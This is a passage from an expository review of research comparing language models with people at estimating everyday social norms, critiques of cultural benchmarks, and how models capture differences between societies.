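Strimling and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of society's shared norm than a statement of personal preference. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think, as evidence that people routinely try to infer others' attitudes.

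The defence is partly right. Someone who sees no harm in belching may still rate belching in an elevator close to 0 because they know how other people regard it. But pluralistic ignorance can arise only if people distinguish their own view from the one they attribute to others. A rating may combine the two, and the survey cannot separate them. Repeating the survey, as Boster did with manioc, would help somewhat, because a participant who gave the same unusual rating a month later would more likely be expressing a settled view than guessing. The simplest solution is to give people and models the same task, as Strimling and colleagues recommended.

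### When people estimate the average too

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the same four researchers (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) then asked 320 people to estimate the American averages for the 555 scenarios and compared them with six language models. The models clearly outperformed the average person. This removes the main objection to the earlier study, since the people were no longer giving their own opinions. The result is also more modest than the earlier headline that models outperformed nearly everyone.

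The experiment also showed that people did badly because they often gave extreme answers even when asked for an average, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong. Averages are rarely extreme: if 80% of people rate a behaviour 0 and the rest rate it 5, the average is 1. Someone who answers 0 has understood the norm but not accounted for the minority. The task therefore tests the ability to estimate averages as well as knowledge of norms, and people seldom need to put a number on average opinion. An Iranian host who can tell a ritual offer from a sincere one might still be poor at estimating how 40 other Iranians would rate a guest's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 9.

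Language models may be well suited to this task because their training text comes from so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that training combines these contributions, so that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the text. If so, a model starts with something like an average opinion, while a person has to adjust from their own. The same account predicts that models will make the same errors wherever writing misrepresents what people think.

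Newer models outperformed a smaller share of people in a later study. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 other scenarios in 90 societies. Depending on the model, they outperformed an average of 46% to 82% of a society's respondents. As in the 2025 study, respondents gave their own opinions, but the scenarios, rating scale and societies were different, so the lower figures don't show that the models have become worse at predicting American norms.

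### Where the models go wrong

The 2025 study lists the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest from the consensus. The table gives people's average rating and each model's error. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
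| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | +3.19 | +2.22 | −1.20 | +3.07 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | +2.88 | +1.99 | +2.70 | +1.07 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
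| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |

Of the later models' 30 errors in the table, 24 are in the same direction as GPT-4.5's, though some are much smaller. None of the later models repeated GPT-4.5's worst error, about waving to a friend in one's own room. GPT-5 did not underestimate how appropriate people find reading in church, and it was almost exactly right about reading in class, where Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than GPT-4.5. The table includes only GPT-4.5's worst scenarios, so it leaves out any large errors that only the later models made.

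In seven of the ten scenarios, people's average rating was between 4.0 and 5.4, near the middle of the scale. GPT-4.5's estimates for these seven were far from the middle, at about 1.3 for mumbling and between 7.4 and 8.0 for the rest. An average near the middle can mean that most people gave middling ratings, but it can also mean that they disagreed or pictured different things. The largest standard error for any scenario was 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4, so people were deeply divided on at least one scenario. In such cases, GPT-4.5 may have rated one version of the scene instead of estimating how a mixed group would respond. If so, its mistake resembled the all-or-nothing answers some people gave in the follow-up. Eriksson and colleagues found a related tendency in newer models, whose ratings varied more across scenarios within a society than people's did.

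### What might explain the errors

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the errors may show the limits of learning from patterns in text, and discuss three examples. The phrase "reading in church" is ambiguous. People probably thought of the hymns, prayers and scripture that a congregation reads together, while the models' answers may have reflected a different meaning, such as reading a novel during the sermon. The same explanation fits reading in class, where students usually read what the teacher has assigned.

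This kind of ambiguity is relevant to schemas because the wording doesn't say what the person is reading, and a schema for a church service would fill that in. A model that assumes the person is reading a novel has used the wrong default. But GPT-5 rated reading in church at about 8.1, even higher than people did, and reading in class at 7.7. It had no more experience of churches or classrooms than the other models, so this error does not show a fixed limit on what a model can learn without such experience. Neither does the error on waving to a friend in one's own room. GPT-4.5 may have been unsure who would be there to wave at, and three months later no other model had the problem.

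All four models overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies. GPT-5 made the largest error, although it had the best R². The researchers suspect a bias in what people write and film, since stories often show a couple kissing in a cinema but seldom show the irritation of the person behind them. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. If it is right, models should also overestimate the appropriateness of kissing in other places where stories often show it.

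Written advice could also mislead a model. Career guides often tell candidates to accept a glass of water and take notes at a job interview. People gave both behaviours only middling ratings, while the models mostly rated them highly. A model may have learned what advisers recommend instead of what most people think, though nobody has tested this either.

Mumbling at the movies looks like the best evidence that models make mistakes because they lack experience. All four models underestimated how appropriate people find it by two to three points. The researchers argue that the word "mumble" usually sounds negative, but that speaking in a low voice is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. People learn this by going to the cinema, but they also write about it, so a model could easily have read that one should whisper there. The difficulty may be with the word "mumble", which means speaking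 unclearly and not necessarily quietly. Replacing it with "whisper" would test this. If the models then agreed with people, they would have misjudged how the participants understood "mumble". If they still gave low ratings, the case for missing experience would be stronger.

Ambiguous wording has the most support of the three explanations, because only some models made the errors and many of the errors occurred where people's ratings averaged near the middle. Missing experience has the least support, though it may still explain some errors. All the models lack experience, so that alone can't explain why they differ.

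Strimling and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to predict norms from "linguistic data alone", which they present as a challenge to strong theories of embodiment. The models predict norms for situations they have never been in, such as sitting in a cinema, so their accuracy counts against the claim that predicting a norm requires living by it. But it does not show that they learned the norms only from written text, because all four models also accept images, and their developers tuned them partly with people's judgements of their answers.

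### Shared errors and mixed crowds

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The errors of OpenAI's two models correlated at 0.48, so coming from the same company did not make their errors especially similar.

A small part of each correlation comes from chance error in the survey. If chance made people's average too high for some scenario, every model would appear to underestimate it. Given a standard error of 0.32 and the size of the models' errors, this alone would produce correlations of roughly 0.1. The rest is large enough to show that the models have similar weaknesses, but they also have many of their own, since even the highest correlation, 0.60, means that two models' errors had only 36% of their variance in common.

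Shared errors limit what anyone can gain by combining models. Suppose that n estimates have errors of the same typical size s, centred on zero, and that any two of them correlate at r. The typical error of their average is then:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The four models' errors correlated at 0.49 on average, so averaging four such models reduces the typical error by only about a fifth. Averaging any number of them could reduce it by at most 30%. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging four estimates would halve the typical error, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to a tenth.

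The results of the follow-up experiment fit this calculation. Averaging the six models' estimates improved them little, because the models made such similar errors. Individual people made much larger errors than the models, but their errors differed, so averaging people's estimates improved them dramatically. Mixed groups of people and models substantially outperformed groups of either kind alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), a separate study of mixed groups, found much the same for bias. Averaging reduced bias in model-only groups but did not eliminate it, because the models were too similar. Even fairly small mixed groups combined the models' accuracy with people's diversity.

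The gain from mixing suggests that people's estimates contained information about American norms that the models' estimates lacked. People may have learned this information in places like churches and cinemas, or they may have been better than the models at guessing how other participants would understand a phrase like "read in church". Some of the gain could come from moving the models' more extreme estimates towards the middle, which requires no special knowledge of any scenario.

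## Testing for facts and testing for structure

The 555 scenarios cover a single country and use a survey average as the standard. Most tests of what language models know about culture cover many countries and use an answer key. Researchers use these fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, to compare models. Critics argue that a model can do well on them with stored facts alone, and several groups have built tests of how a model's knowledge of cultures fits together.

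### What a cultural benchmark asks

The benchmark GeoMLAMA includes the question of which side of the road people usually drive on in Iran. IndoCulture, which covers daily life in 11 Indonesian provinces, gives the start of a scene and three possible endings, one of them correct. *NormAd* (2024) describes everyday situations in 75 countries, and the model has to judge whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. In an invented example, a guest in Tehran accepts food the first time it is offered. NormAd also varies the amount of help in the prompt, which may name only the country, add a value that people there hold, or state the rule of thumb that decides the case.

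A model can answer the driving question from one sentence in an encyclopaedia. If the prompt for the Tehran item states that guests should refuse twice, the model only has to apply that rule, which the guidebook visitor can do too. The version that names only the country is closer to a test of schemas because the model has to supply the rule itself. But travel websites list the etiquette of most countries, so a model could still pass by recalling and applying the rule.

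Some evidence suggests that these benchmarks measure different things. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identified the artificial neurons in six models that contributed most to answers about one country, and switched them off. On BLEnD and CulturalBench, two benchmarks of everyday and cultural knowledge, scores fell most for the matching country. On NormAd, which tests etiquette, there was no clear pattern. Models may judge etiquette partly from general ideas of politeness instead of facts about one country. However, using factual questions to choose the neurons would also produce this result.

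Some designers have written questions that are harder to answer from a single fact. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) uses Indonesian questions that require several facts in turn. An invented example is "What do people eat for breakfast in the city where a certain dance began?" No single sentence is likely to contain the answer, but a model can still work it out from two memorised facts.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that accumulating facts does not give a model "deeper cultural schemas". Their benchmark has 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish, set in scenes such as food festivals and art exhibitions. The items are built around concepts such as the Chinese *yuan*, which the Spanish word for destiny does not quite translate. When the prompt did not explain the concepts, the best average score was 0.41, by GPT-4o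 in Chinese. Scores rose when the prompt included explanations. An explanation may supply a fact the model lacked or help it use one it already had, and the scores don't show which happened. Only the second case resembles the guidebook visitor's difficulty at the table.

### An anthropological critique

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks, which they chose by hand, and sorted them by the idea of culture behind each one:

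- **Knowledge:** culture is a body of facts about things like foods and holidays, as in CulturalBench.
- **Preference:** culture is a set of shared attitudes, as in NormAd, which compares models with people's combined judgements.
- **Dynamics** (the abstract calls it "performance"): culture is something people do in a particular situation, and its meaning depends on the speaker, the audience and the occasion.
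- **Bias:** culture appears as stereotypes, which the benchmark looks for in a model's output.

Dynamics is the category closest to cultural schemas. A benchmark can fit more than one category, and BLEnD counts as both knowledge and dynamics. Most prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also identified six recurring faults. Their table of faults has 21 rows, but its caption gives the number of benchmarks as 20.

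| Fault | Benchmarks affected, of 21 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing on sources where Western, urban internet users predominate | 20 | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit |
| Treating countries as cultures | 6 | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| Letting a few annotators represent a group | 16 | BLEnD |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | 7 | MoralBench relies on a theory built from Western samples |
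| Assuming that a culture agrees | 6 | NormAd takes the majority's judgement as correct |
| Leaving out context | 4 | CulturalAtlas reduces culture to trivia |

The counts are only a rough guide. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't mark NormAd as treating countries as cultures, although it sorts etiquette by country. They criticise BBQ, a benchmark of stereotypes, for leaving out social history, but don't mark it as lacking context. The work they cite for another entry, CoCo-LM, describes a method for training language models, not a cultural benchmark.

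AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help lead every stage of a benchmark's design, and that members of the cultures help write the scenarios. Designers should treat nationality as only one part of a person's identity. Annotators should be able to express doubt and explain their answers, and the benchmark should record their disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. They also want researchers to observe models in open-ended interactions, much as an ethnographer observes people, and to combine all four ideas of culture.

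*Hire Your Anthropologist!* is a qualitative position paper. It does not measure how much any fault changes a model's score, or whether a benchmark that followed its recommendations would rank models differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not claim that their 20 benchmarks are representative, and they did not study how better benchmarks would affect the people who use language models. The six faults do not include memorisation, so a model could pass a benchmark free of all six if its training text discussed the same situations.

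In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) tested the assumption of agreement with the consensus analysis that Romney and colleagues developed. They compared models with people on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in ten countries, some ethnically uniform and others mixed. For each country, they collected 60 sets of model answers, using ten models with six prompts each. In some cases the models formed no coherent consensus, and in others they agreed with each other far more than people do.

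*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that survey-based scores of how well a model matches a culture are unstable across question formats. Matching a culture on some issues also did not predict matching it on others. But a culturally competent person changes their answers too, depending on the situation. *Repertoires, Not Scores* therefore proposes a measure called persistence:

persistence = shift between meaningful contexts / shift between incidental changes

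Suppose a model's preference for an indirect request rises by 30 percentage points when the listener is a boss instead of a friend, and moves by 10 points when someone rewords the question. Its persistence, the ratio of these two changes, is 3. A value near 1 would suggest that the model reacts to wording about as much as to the social situation. Persistence measures part of what it means for a situation to activate a schema, but a model that has memorised the advice to be more indirect with a boss would also score well.

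### Handling an unfamiliar culture

No benchmark can include every culture. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) points out that any combination of traits such as region, religion and age can define a group with its own way of life, and that these ways of life change. A model will therefore always have users whose culture no test has covered. High scores measure only knowledge of the cultures in the test. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) also says that most benchmarks measure knowledge, and describes newer tests that use multi-turn conversations.

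Saha and colleagues argue that models need meta-cultural competence, the ability to notice cultural differences and learn about a new culture efficiently. One part is variational awareness, a reasonable idea of what people do in different places and how common each practice is. The other is the model's ability to explain its assumptions, admit gaps in its knowledge, and fill them by asking the user only a few questions.

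Their example of variational awareness is driving. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries. A model with variational awareness should be unsure which side people drive on until someone names a country, and then become much surer. Saha and colleagues measure its uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability the model gives to answer *d*. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, and 1 if it divides its probability equally between two answers. For each country *c*, they calculate how much uncertainty falls when the question names the country:

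Δ(c) = H(no country named) − H(country *c* named)

Suppose a model gives "right" a probability of 67% when the question names no country, which has an entropy of about 0.92. When the question mentions Kenya, where people drive on the left, the model gives "left" 95%, and its entropy falls to 0.29, a difference of 0.63. Another model might give "right" 95% by default and "left" only 60% for Kenya. Its entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.97, a difference of −0.68. That model treats the more common practice as universal until the question mentions an exception.

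Saha and colleagues demonstrated the measure by giving Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 25 questions from GeoMLAMA with and without the names of five countries.

| | China | India | Iran | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in entropy | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Questions on which entropy fell | 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Correct answers | 44% | 44% | 44% | 48% | 36% |

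For every country, naming it reduced the model's uncertainty (entropy) on fewer than half the questions. The model was least accurate about the United States, although its entropy fell most there. There were only 25 questions and the results varied widely, so only Iran's average change clearly differs from zero.

Naming a country changes what the model expects without stating a rule, somewhat as a situation does for a person. But the score depends on how certain the model becomes, whether or not it is right. A model that became sure that Kenyans drive on the right would score as well as one that became sure they drive on the left. A memorised list of every country's driving side would also score well, because it contains both each country's answer and the overall proportions.

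Meta-cultural competence is also different from having a cultural schema. The Iranian host has a schema for *taarof* but may not realise that a foreign guest's first refusal is sincere. A visitor who asks good questions may handle the dinner well without the schema. A model could therefore handle unfamiliar cultures well without having the schemas of any particular one.

### Patterns of similarity between countries

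*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tests knowledge of cultural variation on a much larger scale. It covers eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion and currency. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method.

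The researchers ask the model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They use these probabilities to build a table of how similar each country is to every other, then reduce the table to two numbers. The effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the countries, and the spectral gap ratio measures how far the countries share one dominant pattern.

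Both numbers depend on the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the similarity each independent pattern accounts for. The standard formula for effective rank is:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the kth eigenvalue's share of the total. A simple version of the gap ratio divides the largest eigenvalue by the second largest. Consensus analysis uses a similar check to confirm that one pattern of agreement dominates. The table applies both formulas to four imaginary countries, with similarities from 0 to 1.

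| Domain | Similarity between countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.9 for every pair | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 | 37 |
| Currency | 0 for every pair | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Religion | 1 within each of two pairs, 0 between them | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Food | 0.5 for every pair | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 |

MBZUAI describes four types of structure. House numbers follow one widely shared pattern, while every country has its own currency. A few religions divide the world into blocks. Food varies a great deal, but countries share staples and ways of cooking.

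The human baseline came from 80 people from 16 world regions, who ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. Newer instruction-tuned models matched the human rankings better than older ones, but size made little consistent difference. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

All eight models put food in the same category as currency, as if national cuisines had almost nothing in common. The researchers conclude that models learn national foods as separate, stereotyped labels. This conclusion is more convincing for everyday food than for national dishes, because survey respondents placed convenience foods near the common end of their ranking but, like the models, placed national dishes near currency.

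The test does capture something that is mostly unstated. The researchers never ask the model which countries are alike, so the pattern has to emerge from separate answers. A model could still produce it from memory, since a complete set of memorised facts about 170 cuisines would contain all the similarities between them. The two numbers also don't depend on which country is which, so the eigenvalues would stay the same if a model consistently swapped Iran's cuisine with Peru's. Finally, the test measures similarities between countries, not the links a schema makes between parts of a situation, such as an offer and a refusal. An Iranian cook can have a rich schema for dinner without knowing which other countries' cuisines resemble Iran's.

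The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts how well a model helps someone from an unfamiliar culture. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with a simulated user based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural test, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes, while the Gemma models did worse. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations, and their rankings agreed with the automated judge's, though they found the recipes repetitive and shallow. This experiment comes closer to testing the second part of meta-cultural competence, finding out about the user. But with only six models, the result may reflect other differences between the Llama and Gemma families. The tests were all in English and included none of the largest commercial models.

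### Chains of expected actions

Unlike a list of dishes, a schema for breakfast includes the order in which people usually do things. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* tries to recover such sequences from GPT-4o. Junior Tonga, the paper's lead author, says in MBZUAI's *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026) that the idea came from how people "infer far more than what is explicitly observed".

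The researchers first ask GPT-4o for if-then statements about a topic in a named country. For breakfast in Indonesia, one statement is that someone who looks for breakfast will find *soto ayam*, a chicken soup. The statements describe what a person needs to do before an action, what they do next, how the action affects them, and how other people react and are affected. GPT-4o then fills in the steps between two actions and suggests what follows. In this example, it adds eating *lontong* (a rice cake) and choosing a traditional side dish before the soup. A program merges actions that are nearly the same, and the process repeats three times. The result is a cultural commonsense graph, a network of actions linked in many chains.

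The researchers built graphs for five countries and collected 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' other languages. Two native speakers per country rated samples. The table gives the percentage of positive ratings, with the English version first.

| Country | Specific to the culture | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8 / 59.1 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
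| Egypt | 56.9 / 13.4 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 83.4 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

The English chains score higher on average for correctness and cultural specificity, but in these four countries the native-language chains score higher for coherence, averaging 71.9% against 70.4%. The researchers conclude that English works better on all three measures, but this holds for coherence only if the average includes England, which has no second language to compare. Many correct statements were not specific to the culture. For England, raters judged 96.6% of the statements correct but only 40% specific.

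These chains capture how a schema fills in unstated steps, and they closely resemble the restaurant script Schank and Abelson wrote by hand. But the researchers name the country and ask for the sequence, so GPT-4o is producing declarative knowledge. A travel article about an Indonesian breakfast could supply most of a chain. The raters judged whether the actions made sense together, not whether Indonesians usually perform them in that order.

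The researchers then added statements or chains from the graphs to the prompts of 12 smaller models. On IndoCulture, average accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. On ArabCulture, a similar benchmark for 13 Arab countries, only Arabic statements raised the average, by 0.4 points. Some models' scores changed far more. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 49.3% to 59.6% with Arabic statements, while the instruction-tuned version of Llama3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 37.2%. The chains helped more with writing. When three models wrote short stories in English about China, Indonesia and Egypt, raters found the stories written with chains more culturally relevant in all nine combinations of model and country.

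Asking the models to reason step by step lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points on IndoCulture and 4.6 points on ArabCulture. The researchers suggest that cultural common sense depends more on intuition than on explicit reasoning. This would fit the idea that people use schemas without deliberating, but the drop may have another cause. On ArabCulture, all three instruction-tuned models fell from between 48% and 58% to about 34%, the score expected from guessing among three answers. A slight loss of intuition would hardly reduce all three to chance. The models may have failed to give a usable answer after their reasoning, as small models sometimes do. On IndoCulture, reasoning raised the score of the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B from 55.5% to 59%.

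## Estimating how norms differ between societies

Etiquette benchmarks such as NormAd test whether models can judge if a behaviour is acceptable in a given country, but societies often differ in degree. People in two countries may both disapprove of kissing on a bus, one much more strongly than the other. To test whether language models can estimate such differences, Eriksson and colleagues compared four models' estimates with the answers people in 90 societies gave to the same survey questions. The models' estimated differences were on average less than half the measured size, and the models were often wrong about which societies are stricter.

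### The survey

The human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Kimmo Eriksson and a large network of collaborators describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Between July 2023 and May 2024, they surveyed 25,422 people about 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as talking, crying or flirting, with one of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library or a party. Each participant answered in a local language and rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-step scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). A society's norm for a scenario is the average of its participants' ratings, typically about 54 of them.

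The samples are not nationally representative. Local researchers recruited people by email, through social media or through survey companies, and in the average society 70% of participants were students. Students probably did not distort the results much, since their averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples. The samples also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well on values, with correlations across societies of 0.85 for belief in God and 0.73 for attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Most of the societies are whole countries, so the survey shares the weakness of benchmarks that equate a country with a culture.

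People around the world largely agreed on which scenarios were more appropriate, and norms varied far more across situations than across societies. A model could therefore predict any one society's norms quite well by giving the world average for every scenario. This makes the models' success with American norms weak evidence that they have learned what is distinctive about the United States.

### Size and pattern

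Eriksson and colleagues separated two questions: how much societies differ, and which ones are stricter. They measured the size of the differences by compression, which they calculated for each scenario:

compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey averages across societies

SD is the standard deviation. A value below one means that the model's estimates vary too little between societies. They measured the pattern with the cross-cultural correlation, which is the correlation across societies between the model's estimates and the survey averages for one scenario. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other, as this invented example of one scenario in five societies shows.

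| | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Society B | −1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Society C | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Society D | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Society E | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| Compression | | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0.3 |

Model X ranks the societies correctly, but the differences it estimates between them are only 40% of their real size. Model Y gets the overall spread right but ranks C as the strictest, when it is in the middle, and E as average, when it is the most permissive.

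The two measures together determine how useful the estimates are. Suppose a model gets the overall average right. Its squared error, as a fraction of the error from giving every society that same average, is:

1 − 2rc + c²

Here r is the correlation and c is the compression. The result is 0.36 for Model X and 1.4 for Model Y, so assuming that all five societies were identical would give a smaller error than using Model Y. For a given correlation, the error is smallest when c equals r. We would therefore expect a sensible estimator with little information about the pattern to compress the differences between societies, making them look more alike.

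### What the models estimated

The researchers prompted the models much as in the study of American norms, but named each of the 90 societies in turn. They tested GPT-5 first, then registered two predictions before testing three newer models. The first was that the models would underestimate the differences between societies, and the second concerned vulgar behaviour. Both predictions held for the newer models.

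| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | The same, corrected for noise | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The last column shows how well each model's estimates correlated with a society's averages across the 150 scenarios. These correlations are high because the estimates reflect which behaviours people generally accept. The much lower figures in the second column show how little the models capture of the ways societies differ. The table does not rank the models fairly, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not.

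Applying the formula above to the average figures gives only rough results, because scenarios vary. GPT-5's squared error would be about 2% smaller than the error from assuming no differences between societies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's would be about 9% smaller, and Claude Opus 4.6's would be no smaller. Stretching GPT-5's estimates to the right spread would increase its squared error by about half, so the weak correlation is a more serious problem than the compression.

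Other ways of asking made little difference. Compression stayed well below one when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general barely improved its match with the students' ratings.

The share of respondents that each model outperformed varied widely between societies. In a typical society, GPT-5 was closer to the average than 55% of respondents, but the figure ranged from 5% to 94%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 82%, with a range from 17% to 99%. Claude did best in this comparison despite having the lowest cross-cultural correlation, so outperforming individuals evidently requires little knowledge of how societies differ. A better comparison would ask people to estimate norms in other societies, which they might do no better than the models.

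### Kissing and talking

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other three models' correlations followed much the same order across behaviours.

The survey also asked some participants for the main reason someone might disapprove of a behaviour, with options including that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better the models identified which societies were stricter. This link remained after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed on each scenario, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. They found no such link for "inconsiderate" and a weak negative one for "lacking in sense".

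Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity than about other cultural differences. Guidebooks warn couples not to kiss in public in some countries, but they rarely compare how people feel about someone talking on a pavement. This would fit schema theory, since people seldom state what everyone around them takes for granted. A model that learned mostly from explicit statements would then capture the differences that people discuss and miss the others. The researchers call their interpretation provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours, and they did not measure how often people write about each one.

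The survey's results suggest another explanation. Societies that put more weight on individual freedom and care than on loyalty, authority and purity tend to be more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour. They are relatively stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, which works against their general permissiveness. A model that had learned only that liberal societies are more permissive would therefore predict norms about kissing well and norms about arguing badly, even if its training data contained nothing about either behaviour in a particular country. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models on societies that are unusually strict or permissive about kissing given their general values, because only a model with specific information about those societies would predict their norms correctly.

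A test of change over time fits the first explanation a little better. The researchers asked the models to estimate norms in 26 societies now and twenty years ago, then compared the estimated changes with those measured between a survey from 2000 to 2003 and the new one. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.24, but this fell to −0.08 when the researchers left out the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones. The same exclusion lowered Claude Opus 4.6's correlation from 0.23 to almost zero. The spread of personal audio devices is well documented, and these two models' estimates seem to have captured little other change. GPT-5.4 showed no ability to estimate change, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was still 0.35 without the headphone scenarios.

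### Development and language

The models' estimates were more accurate for more developed societies. The researchers first removed any general tendency to rate a society too high or too low, then compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations were between −0.52 and −0.77.

Much of this link may reflect two properties of people's ratings rather than what the models know about each society. In more developed societies, average ratings differed more from one scenario to another. All four models exaggerated such differences, so they made larger errors where the real ratings were close together. More developed societies also tended to have more typical norms. Adjusting for both properties mostly removed the link with development, which was no longer statistically significant in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The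 adjustment isn't conclusive, because the spread of ratings is closely related to development. Data quality may also contribute, since the share of participants who passed an attention check varied widely between societies, and careless answers would pull a society's averages closer together.

The researchers also measured how much of each society's departure from the world average the models recovered. All four models recovered the most in Asia, where the average ranged from 26% to 44%, compared with 18% to 29% in the West. The models may therefore predict Western norms well partly because the ratings they usually give are close to Western ones, without capturing more of what is distinctive about Western societies than about others.

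English prompts could also hide knowledge that a model acquired from text in other languages. To test this, the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. The cross-cultural correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and between 22% and 69% of the missing variation appeared. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, however, using each society's own language roughly doubled the differences that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated but hardly changed how well they matched the surveyed differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) similarly found that a model's moral judgements varied between languages without preserving the moral differences between countries.

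Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Any difference between a model's estimates for the two must therefore come from the country's name rather than the language. None of the four models recovered the surveyed differences in either English or Arabic. On a measure where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, they scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. These scores may slightly understate the models' performance, because the Saudi survey did not include kissing, one of the behaviours on which they do best. The results still suggest that the models either estimate much the same norms for both countries or get the differences between them wrong.

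### The default society

When the researchers named no society, three models gave ratings that most resembled their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The United States was not especially typical in the models' estimates, so the match is not simply a result of its being average.

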